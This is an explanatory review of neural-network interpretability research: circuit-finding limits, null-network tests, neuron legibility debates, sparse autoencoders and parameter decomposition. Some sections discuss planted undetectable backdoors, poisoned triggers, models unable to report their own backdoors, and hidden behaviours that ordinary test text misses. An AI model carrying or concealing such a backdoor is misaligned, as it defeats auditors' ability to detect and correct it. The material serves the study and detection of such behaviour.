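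Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest models learned the mango task, but the maps reached perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

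But a map that exists may be hard to learn, and may not generalise once learned. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. In a separate task with a small network, the maps never exceeded about 50 per cent accuracy for one algorithm, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity. Testing on new names therefore seems a useful safeguard, though the theorem doesn't establish how much generalisation is enough. The proof would also no longer apply if researchers used only linear maps, but this restriction assumes that the network encodes the relevant information linearly. If it doesn't, they could miss a real mechanism.

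### Mechanisms hidden on purpose

The previous results hold even when nobody is hiding anything. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a company that trains a classifier for a client, such as a bank screening loan applications, and secretly plants a behaviour that only the holder of a key can trigger. They prove that such a backdoor can be impossible to detect efficiently if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

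The guarantee holds for any classifier against an inspector who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. For certain simple types of model, it also holds against an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The proof of this stronger guarantee doesn't cover large language models, but it refutes the general claim that full access to a network is always enough to find out what it can do. How the trigger was planted matters. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an inspector with full access and enough labelled examples can reconstruct a trigger that entered a model only through the labels of its training data.

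### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small areas without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Probes, circuit searches, causal abstraction and the autoencoders researchers use to look for features have all done this.

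The paper proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, which may be wrong and needs a statement of uncertainty. Researchers should specify which questions the explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They should then run the same method on null networks, which have the same architecture but lack the learned mechanism, for instance because their weights are random. If B null networks are tested and k of them score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

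p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

One demonstration used probes to predict whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an early language model. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The comparison measures how much the trained layers add, so the other layers may still contain grammatical information. Much of that information is already present in the token embeddings and survives random processing.

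A third test used the smaller of the two Pythia models that learned the mango task. Using the embeddings alone, probes explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the latitude and longitude of named places. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. In the final layers the difference was well beyond chance, so the model had learned something about geography that wasn't in its embeddings.

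Null networks help expose false discoveries, but they can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the real network. To do that, the paper recommends testing the network in more ways, especially by intervening on individual parts. In the exclusive-or example, suppose both statements are false and we force n₁ to 1. The output rises to 1 and the answer becomes yes, but someone who believed that only n₃ and n₄ mattered would predict no change. Forcing n₂ and n₃ to 1 in separate trials rules out the remaining partial circuits. This leaves the whole network as the only explanation, and it doesn't simplify anything.

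*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the same result for an even smaller network, in which two neurons copy the input and either one is enough to produce the output. It also acknowledges that nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish between the candidate explanations in a large model, where backup routes may operate only in some contexts. If the evidence can't distinguish between them, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

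### Do the proofs apply to trained networks?

The complexity results concern the worst case. They show that no efficient method works on every network, but trained networks may be easier to analyse than the worst ones. For example, the satisfiability problem is also NP-complete, yet programs often solve large instances of it. Adolfi and colleagues note that researchers could translate several circuit questions into satisfiability problems and use the same programs.

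They accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often give inconsistent or unfaithful circuits. That evidence is hard to interpret. A method could return different circuits because the search is hard, or because the network contains several circuits that work. The proofs justify doubt about any claim to have found the smallest circuit in a large model, but they don't rule out finding useful ones.

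The objection is weaker against the other arguments, because Méloux and colleagues found rival explanations in trained networks, and Sutter and colleagues trained the maps they had proved to exist. Worst cases are also what matter for a planted backdoor, because somebody chooses the network to defeat inspection.

### When rival explanations are harmless

Whether non-uniqueness matters depends on how the competing descriptions differ. The logical and arithmetical descriptions of n₃ and n₄ predict the same answer for every input and for every swap of activations between inputs. They differ only under other interventions, such as forcing n₃ to 3, a value it never normally takes. If we do this when both statements are true, the arithmetical description correctly predicts yes, because 3 − 2 = 1, while the logical one still predicts no. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network's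 normal behaviour can use either description.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that some non-uniqueness is unavoidable, because any interpretation must choose a level of detail, and one circuit can have a valid interpretation at each level. On this view, interpretations at different levels needn't conflict.

Competing explanations that agree only on the inputs tested so far are more worrying. Neurons n₁ and n₃ each explain the answer when only a is true, but the two explanations lead to different predictions on other inputs. An auditor who has confirmed one explanation of a model's good behaviour may rely on it in situations where another explanation would have led them to expect bad behaviour.

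The choice also matters to anyone who wants to know the model's actual reason. Ramsey and colleagues argued that it made no sense to ask which stored proposition had produced their network's answer. In the exclusive-or network, a similar question has an answer. When only a is true, n₁ and n₃ are both active, and either would have been enough. Clouseau might likewise have two beliefs that each justify calling the butler a liar. Naming only one as his reason would be wrong, even if the rest of the explanation predicted everything he said.

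### Limits on self-knowledge

The complexity results apply to any efficient algorithm, so a model that tried to find the smallest circuit behind its own answer would face the same worst-case limits as an outside researcher. But the proofs don't rule out that a model might be able to report an intermediate result without searching for the circuit that produced it.

The backdoor result also implies that, where its guarantee holds, a model can't reliably report its backdoor to people who lack the key. If it could, an inspector could detect the backdoor by asking, which contradicts the proof that it is undetectable. The proof covers classifiers, though, and its strongest form covers only simple ones, so it doesn't settle what a language model could report about a behaviour it acquired in ordinary training.

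A model that had only the same activations and interventions to go on as we do couldn't choose between the rival explanations either. Privileged access could help only if it supplied evidence that distinguished between them. The argument about non-linear maps also applies here, because a model that describes its own activations in words is applying a very complex map to them, and it might describe an orderly algorithm that exists only in the description. As with the alignment maps, we would have to check whether the description correctly predicts what happens in new cases, including cases in which somebody has changed the activations.

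## Inspecting single neurons: are networks as tangled as was thought?

Proofs can show what might go wrong when somebody tries to read a network, but researchers have to inspect networks to find out how often it does. The simplest way is to take one neuron, collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and look for what they have in common. For years, most people who tried this concluded that neurons were a hopeless place to start, but in October 2026 one of them said that they had misread the evidence.

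The dispute that followed is partly about what "readable" means. It can mean that people can label each neuron, that the label predicts what the neuron does on new inputs, or that people understand the computation the neuron takes part in. A label can fit a handful of examples and predict nothing else, and even if every label in a network predicts perfectly, the network can still do something nobody has explained.

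### Cat faces, car fronts and a median score of zero

The most famous tangled neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network on which researchers tried many early interpretability methods. It activated strongly for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers could study such a neuron by collecting the photographs that activated it most, or by generating an image and adjusting its pixels a little at a time to maximize the activation. With these methods, they could understand only about 5 per cent of the neurons in the last layer, according to a Chinese-language article by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*.

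In 2019 Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found what looked like an explanation in one circuit of InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons that detected dogs. They took this to be superposition, meaning that the network had stored the car in a combination of unrelated neurons and later layers would read it back out. They published the circuit in *Zoom In* (2020). In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls that it was the only circuit of this kind they showed and the only one he ever saw.

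Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. A human rater scored the interpretability of its neurons and of features from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits activations into simpler parts), without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which, according to Cammarata, meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

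In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI automated the work. GPT-4 read passages of text together with a neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation. It then received only the explanation and predicted the neuron's activations on further text. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the explanation scored. Cammarata writes that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

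The zero means that a person could not find a label, while the 1.7 per cent is how often a label predicted the activations. Neither figure shows whether the neurons or the tools were at fault. The tools have improved. By 2024 researchers had generated descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model. These scored slightly higher on an automatic quality measure than descriptions that people wrote for a sample (0.61 against 0.55).

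### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. His essay is nearly 26,000 words long. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". The essay's main claim is that the standard examples of tangled neurons were mistakes.

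On the new reading, neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share. 高 reports that fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, while round things like balls and wheels push its activation below zero. The old generated images were misleading because the procedure that made them took shortcuts. InceptionV1's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in images that were supposed to show only what activates the neuron. Cammarata's team constrained the procedure to follow the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked at what suppresses each neuron, in addition to what excites it.

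The supposed dog neurons turned out to detect something that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Dogs in photographs often do, and so do cars seen from the front. Later layers pass this signal to the circuits for both cars and dogs. The superposition account requires a later neuron to read the combination back out as "car", and Cammarata's strongest point is that none does. He knows of no second published circuit with the right structure.

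Any two things have something in common, so a vague enough label can make any neuron seem to respond to a single feature. For example, a neuron that responds to cats and cars could be labeled "things that people photograph". The V shape is a better explanation because it also covers flames, which nobody had in mind at the start, and because it comes with a prediction about circles that could have been wrong.

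Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. He found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable throughout. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one has several for particular kinds of car.

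However, the retrained network is a different network, so its legibility can't show that the original was legible. Cammarata concedes that the original design still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, but he says even its least legible neurons have only spread into neighbouring territory.

For a harder test, he cut a 480-neuron layer of InceptionV1 to ten neurons and trained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons causes a network to mix unrelated things, this network should have mixed them. According to 高, all ten neurons were legible but broader than before. One of them, for curves and rings, replaced ten earlier neurons that each detected curves at a particular angle.

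The result counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons is enough to make them tangled. It may be easier to reconcile with the theory of superposition, which predicts that features overlap only when they are sparse. Curves appear in most photographs, so the theory may not predict superposition in a layer that detects them.

### How "iy" became "do it yourself"

Cammarata accepts that neurons respond to a variety of things, but attributes most of the variety to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new responses during training, each developing from an earlier one. In a language model, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call its responses a random mixture.

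If superposition explained why a neuron detects a mixture of things, the network could have grouped those things in many other ways that worked almost as well, and knowing one of them would reveal almost nothing about the others. If neurons grow by offshoots, the grouping depends on what the neuron detected earlier in training, and researchers can check this by saving copies of the network during training and examining the neuron in each one.

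That check matters because a story about offshoots is easy to make up afterwards. 高 illustrates the idea with a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and spreads to yellow things, then to round things, to dogs in flower fields and finally to broccoli. With that many steps, one could connect almost any two things. The "diy" example is more persuasive if its stages appeared in that order. Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked, but a stricter test would be to predict a neuron's next offshoot before it grows.

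### Counting the jobs of a neuron

The figure that drew the most attention comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Its neurons are slightly more complicated than the ones in the basic formula for an MLP. Each computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a second sum u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and about −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3 and u is 2, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is only about −0.3. Such a neuron can therefore be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately.

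He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, and that about 7 per cent have two related jobs. About 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

In a footnote, Cammarata warns against relying on these numbers, because they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron that activates most strongly on text about the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines of the period, which could count as one job or three. His tool also counted too many jobs for the Titanic neuron. Some that it listed as unrelated turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary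 mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

Comparing 90 per cent with the 1.7 per cent of 2023 would therefore exaggerate the change, because the two studies used different models and measured different things. The OpenAI project measured how well a label predicted activations, while the audit counted how many jobs a pole has.

### Predicting a neuron from its label

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests prediction directly. The researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. The researchers then gave the descriptions to another model and set it three tasks.

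In the first, the judge predicted whether a neuron would activate in a passage, and it distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because if a neuron detects Colorado, most random passages won't mention the state. Passages about Utah would be a harder test of the description.

The second task was to simulate the neuron token by token. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and the researchers measured how much of the damage they could undo by putting the simulated activations in its place. Where activations were high, the simulations reversed 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone, which a description that merely sounded right wouldn't achieve. In the third task, the model used the description to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten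 billion tokens.

These are good reasons to believe many labels are predictive, at least for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are in roughly the highest or lowest 3 per cent of the values they take. They also sorted each neuron's effects into modes, according to which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

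The researchers tested how much the weak activations matter by setting them to zero in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept only the 320 with the strongest activations, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by just 2.9 per cent.

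A small average rise in loss can hide a large rise on a few tokens. The average would also rise by 2.9 per cent if the loss on one token in 100 almost quadrupled and the other 99 were unaffected. If the hard steps of a problem depend on neurons with weak activations, removing those neurons could easily disrupt these steps while barely changing the average.

### Larger models need a smaller share but more neurons

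The companion paper measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The test allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token.

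In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other three dense families.

| Dense family | Sizes (number of weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
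| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

None of this contradicts the claim that neurons have sensible labels, but it limits what one can do with them. Somebody who wanted to explain one token from the largest Gemma 3 model would need more than three days to read 286,000 labels at one per second, and would then have to work out how they fit together. AI agents can read faster, but they would also have to combine what they read.

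The group also questions the figure of 320 neurons, because Tigges and colleagues did not alter the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which operates on every token. If that expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18 per cent of the neurons in use. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them to stay within the same limit.

Some of the neatness may also come from the router. If a router sends only certain kinds of token to an expert, the expert's neurons will look selective on those tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai instead grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method, and neurons looked almost as selective within those groups as within the router's. They have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. They have also not yet tested the 90 per cent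 figure.

### What a neuron writes

Most labels describe the inputs that activate a neuron, but a label can also describe what the neuron does once it is active. An MLP neuron adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream each time, multiplied by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) translated these lists into the words they make the model more likely to write.

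One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper, so the neuron looks tangled only when judged by its inputs. The existing automatic description of the neuron, based on when it activates, doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled.

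The "John" neuron makes sense once we know its output, but we can't tell from its label why the model wrote "John" on a given occasion. To find out, we have to look at the earlier neurons that responded to a hacking tool or a Gospel.

Facts are also spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact in a language model, it seems, can be widely distributed and still have parts that people recognise, whereas Ramsey and colleagues had inferred from their network that a fact stored all over a network has no identifiable parts.

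Superposition can occur even if every neuron has exactly one job. The 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their outputs can't all be at right angles to one another. Cammarata's argument concerns only the neurons and leaves open how much the features in the stream interfere.

### Does a labelled network count as an understood one?

Cammarata's critics mostly accept that neurons are more legible than people used to think, but they doubt that this changes much. *MIT Technology Review* collected several responses, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said that it made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. He also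 thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). A year earlier, his team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be right, because Cammarata was counting neuron poles with one main job and Hilton was estimating how much of the model anyone can explain.

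In the four-neuron network for "exclusive or", for example, each neuron has a label that predicts its activation on every input: "a without b", "b without a", "how many are true" and "both are true". Yet someone who had only the labels couldn't tell that the network computes "exclusive or", because that depends on how the output combines the neurons. Even with the output weights, they would have to choose between two rival circuits.

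Cammarata acknowledges that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. There has been some progress on combinations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they used neurons to trace circuits that affect the output. This brings research on neurons closer to explaining a model's computation, but only for the behaviours researchers have chosen to trace.

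Another objection concerns the text that researchers use for testing. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people wanted interpretability in the first place to explain and anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. On this view, a good explanation should reveal more about what the model will do than one could learn by reading the prompt. The post proposes trying the labels on unusual material:

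- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- tokens known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- attempts to get round a model's safeguards

This is a serious gap in the evidence for anyone worried about hidden behaviour. If a neuron contributes to a planted backdoor but the trigger never appears in ordinary text, a label based on such text will omit the neuron's role in the backdoor and still score well on that text.

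Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) offers one way round this. They compared each neuron in a model before and after further training, which helped an auditor find behaviours hidden by the extra training, including backdoors. This requires a copy of the model from before the suspect training, which an outside auditor may not have. They also used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

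## Splitting a network into simpler parts

Neurons are units chosen by a network's designers, and the network's features may lie along other directions. If so, researchers have to find those directions or build a network whose features line up with its neurons. They have tried splitting a model's activations with sparse autoencoders, splitting its weights with parameter decomposition, and training new transformers in which most weights are zero. These methods often rely on a second network that behaves like the original, and an accurate description of the second network can still be wrong about the original.

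### Sparse autoencoders

The toy network squeezed five features into two dimensions. A sparse autoencoder attempts the reverse: it receives only the squeezed activations and has to work out which directions went into them. It is a small network with one hidden layer, far wider than the activations it reads. From activations x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction in activation space. Training on activations from a large amount of text minimises the average of

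‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

which is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, with λ setting the balance between them. The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking every latent and stretching its direction. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the largest latents. In Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a typical autoencoder has 73,728 latents for a layer with 2,304 dimensions, and between 80 and 320 of them are active at a time.

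Researchers often call the latents "features", which assumes that the method worked, but a low loss doesn't guarantee that it did. Suppose features 1 and 3 in the pentagon are both active at strength 1. They produce the same activations as feature 2 alone at strength 0.618. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the false one has the lower loss because its penalty is 0.618λ instead of 2λ.

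Latents get their labels in much the same way as neurons. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description. Korznikov and colleagues scored each label by how accurately a second model could use it to guess which of 100 further passages activated the latent.

Researchers test a latent's effect on the output by steering, which means raising its activation and putting the decoded result back into the model. If the latent is labelled "French", the output should shift towards French. In a stricter test, they replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

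The evidence from steering is mixed. On the AxBench benchmark, autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that this was partly because of how people picked the latents. With a supervised procedure for selecting and labelling them, steering came close to the benchmark's reference method, which trains a small addition to the model's weights. But supervision requires knowing in advance which concept you want, and much of the appeal of autoencoders was that they might find concepts nobody had thought of.

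### Missing, split and absorbed features

Autoencoders leave part of every activation unexplained, and nobody has labels for what that part contains. One autoencoder, with 16 million latents, was trained on a single layer of GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as it would have after 10 per cent of its training (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*).

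Adding latents reduces the error but causes feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. At the extreme, an autoencoder could memorise its training data by giving each passage its own latent. Bushnaq and colleagues measured splitting in transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. A geometric check confirmed that the extra latents were mostly fragments of those in the smaller transcoders. So the number of latents used depends on the size the researcher chose, and we can't infer from it how many features the model has.

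Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "tiger" as directions at right angles, and text about tigers activates both at strength 1. Using one latent for each direction would give a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same activations at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an "animal" latent that activates for every animal except tigers. The label "animal" would look right on almost any sample, but anyone using the latent to detect animals would miss the tigers.

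The results also depend on the random numbers an autoencoder starts from. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared two autoencoders that differed only in these numbers. Each had 131,000 latents and was trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both. Autoencoders that used the penalty were more stable than those that kept a fixed number of latents.

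That figure probably overstates the disagreement. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Different runs also tended to find the same low-dimensional subspaces but divide them differently. For instance, if a network places the hours of the clock around a circle, one run might put its latents at three and seven o'clock and another at four and nine. Both runs would have found the right plane, but neither set of latents would be the one the network uses.

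### Scores that random numbers can match

Random networks are a useful check on autoencoders too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The labels for the autoencoders' features often scored about equally well for the trained and random versions. The results overlapped in the largest model, but in the smallest the random version did noticeably worse. Scores fell to the level of chance only in a control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

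A likely reason is that language is already sparse. The word "serendipitous", for example, is rare, and random layers may scramble its embedding while preserving that sparsity. A latent that detects the word will then get an accurate label, although the network has computed nothing of interest. Heap and colleagues did find that latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, but only in trained models, as one would expect of more abstract features. The autoencoders had apparently picked up some effects of training that the usual scores don't measure.

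Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations with 100 dimensions. They built the activations from 3,200 known directions, or features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, one kind recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Another explained 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained 71 per cent of the variance. The best recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common ones. Someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour would want a method that favours rare features.

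They then used Gemma-2-2B to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay near their random starting values. The restricted versions did about as well as the ordinary ones on label accuracy (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on edits like the one to Paris (0.73 against 0.72).

The "near random" latents could still learn a great deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows an overlap of up to 0.6 with a real feature, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. Completely frozen directions did worse, scoring roughly 0.6 on the edits and explaining 58 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder. But they matched the ordinary autoencoder at detecting concepts in at least one comparison, presumably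 because some of 73,728 random directions will line up with almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests and not as a verdict on autoencoders, which seems fair.

An autoencoder approximately describes the states of the original network, but not the operations that produced them. A model running on the autoencoder's reconstructions is already a substitute for the original network.

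### Splitting the weights

If training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives this as the reason for parameter decomposition. In the three-unit code, for example, a part of the network that responds to both tigers and Tuesdays has the weights (0, 0, 2), which can be split into (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1).

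| Input | Response from (1, −1, 1) | Response from (−1, 1, 1) | Response from (0, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tiger | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Deleting the second piece removes the response to Tuesday and leaves the response to tigers unchanged. Ramsey and colleagues could find no part of Network B that corresponded to its extra proposition, but here the extra response has its own part, spread over all three weights.

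Many other splits add up to the same numbers. For example, we could use (0, 0, 1) plus (0, 0, 1), but deleting either half would weaken both responses. The good split is the one whose pieces we can delete on any input that doesn't need them.

In a real network, each weight matrix becomes a sum

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where each product is a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with v and writes that multiple of u, so it reads one direction and writes another. Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to cover. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, also produces pieces of this form, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the first method in this line, notes that it can't identify mechanisms in superposition. Parameter decomposition can, because it allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

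The version by Bushnaq and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire or did the research through a training programme called MATS, uses a second network to estimate how much each subcomponent matters at each token. The estimate g lies between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1 and checks whether the model's output changes. A subcomponent with g = 1 has to stay, while one with g = 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. The training objective is a weighted sum of five terms:

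| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random removal | Changes in the output when each m is random within its range |
| Adversarial removal | Changes in the output under the most damaging values of m that a search can find |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, for a small positive power p |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that matter on many tokens, through gᵖ log₂(1 + the sum of gᵖ over the batch) |
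| Remainder | The size of Δ |

The removal terms rule out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Without these terms, someone could reproduce the model's answers perfectly by inventing one piece for each training text, fitting it to give the right output on that text, and marking all the others as unimportant. But if unimportant pieces may remain in any combination, the invented ones interfere with one another and ruin the output. The same requirement should prevent splitting, and apparently does. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

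They think this brings the method closer to the mechanism than autoencoders or transcoders, which impose a new architecture and may learn computations the original network couldn't perform. Any combination of subcomponents is a set of weights that the original network could have had.

### What parameter decomposition has found so far

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, leaving out only the matrices that convert between tokens and activations. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents in total and an average of 205 per token.

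Some of the pieces span more than one of the network's built-in parts. For example, a single pair of subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, directs attention to recent tokens in several attention heads at once. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced that attention, while removing others hardly affected it. One of the heads in the second layer attends mostly to the previous token, so a researcher studying heads one at a time would probably attribute this behaviour to that head alone.

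Another subcomponent was active on the first character of emoticons. When Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction it writes, the model finished emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked an easy case. But they could make the edit by hand because they knew what the subcomponent did.

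The model's performance when it runs on these pieces indicates how much of the network they explain. With every subcomponent present and Δ removed, the model performed as well as it had after 82 per cent of its training. This fell to 27 per cent with random removals, and to between 8 and 12 per cent with only the important subcomponents. The last figure is the relevant one for short explanations. It is no better than the 10 per cent for GPT-4, although it covers a whole network rather than one layer. The comparison is rough because training may have used compute more efficiently for one model than for the other.

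A long enough search also found damaging removals. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320, by which point the predictions were useless. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, because a determined adversary can exploit tiny amounts of noise in parts that barely matter, but they aren't sure how much robustness is enough.

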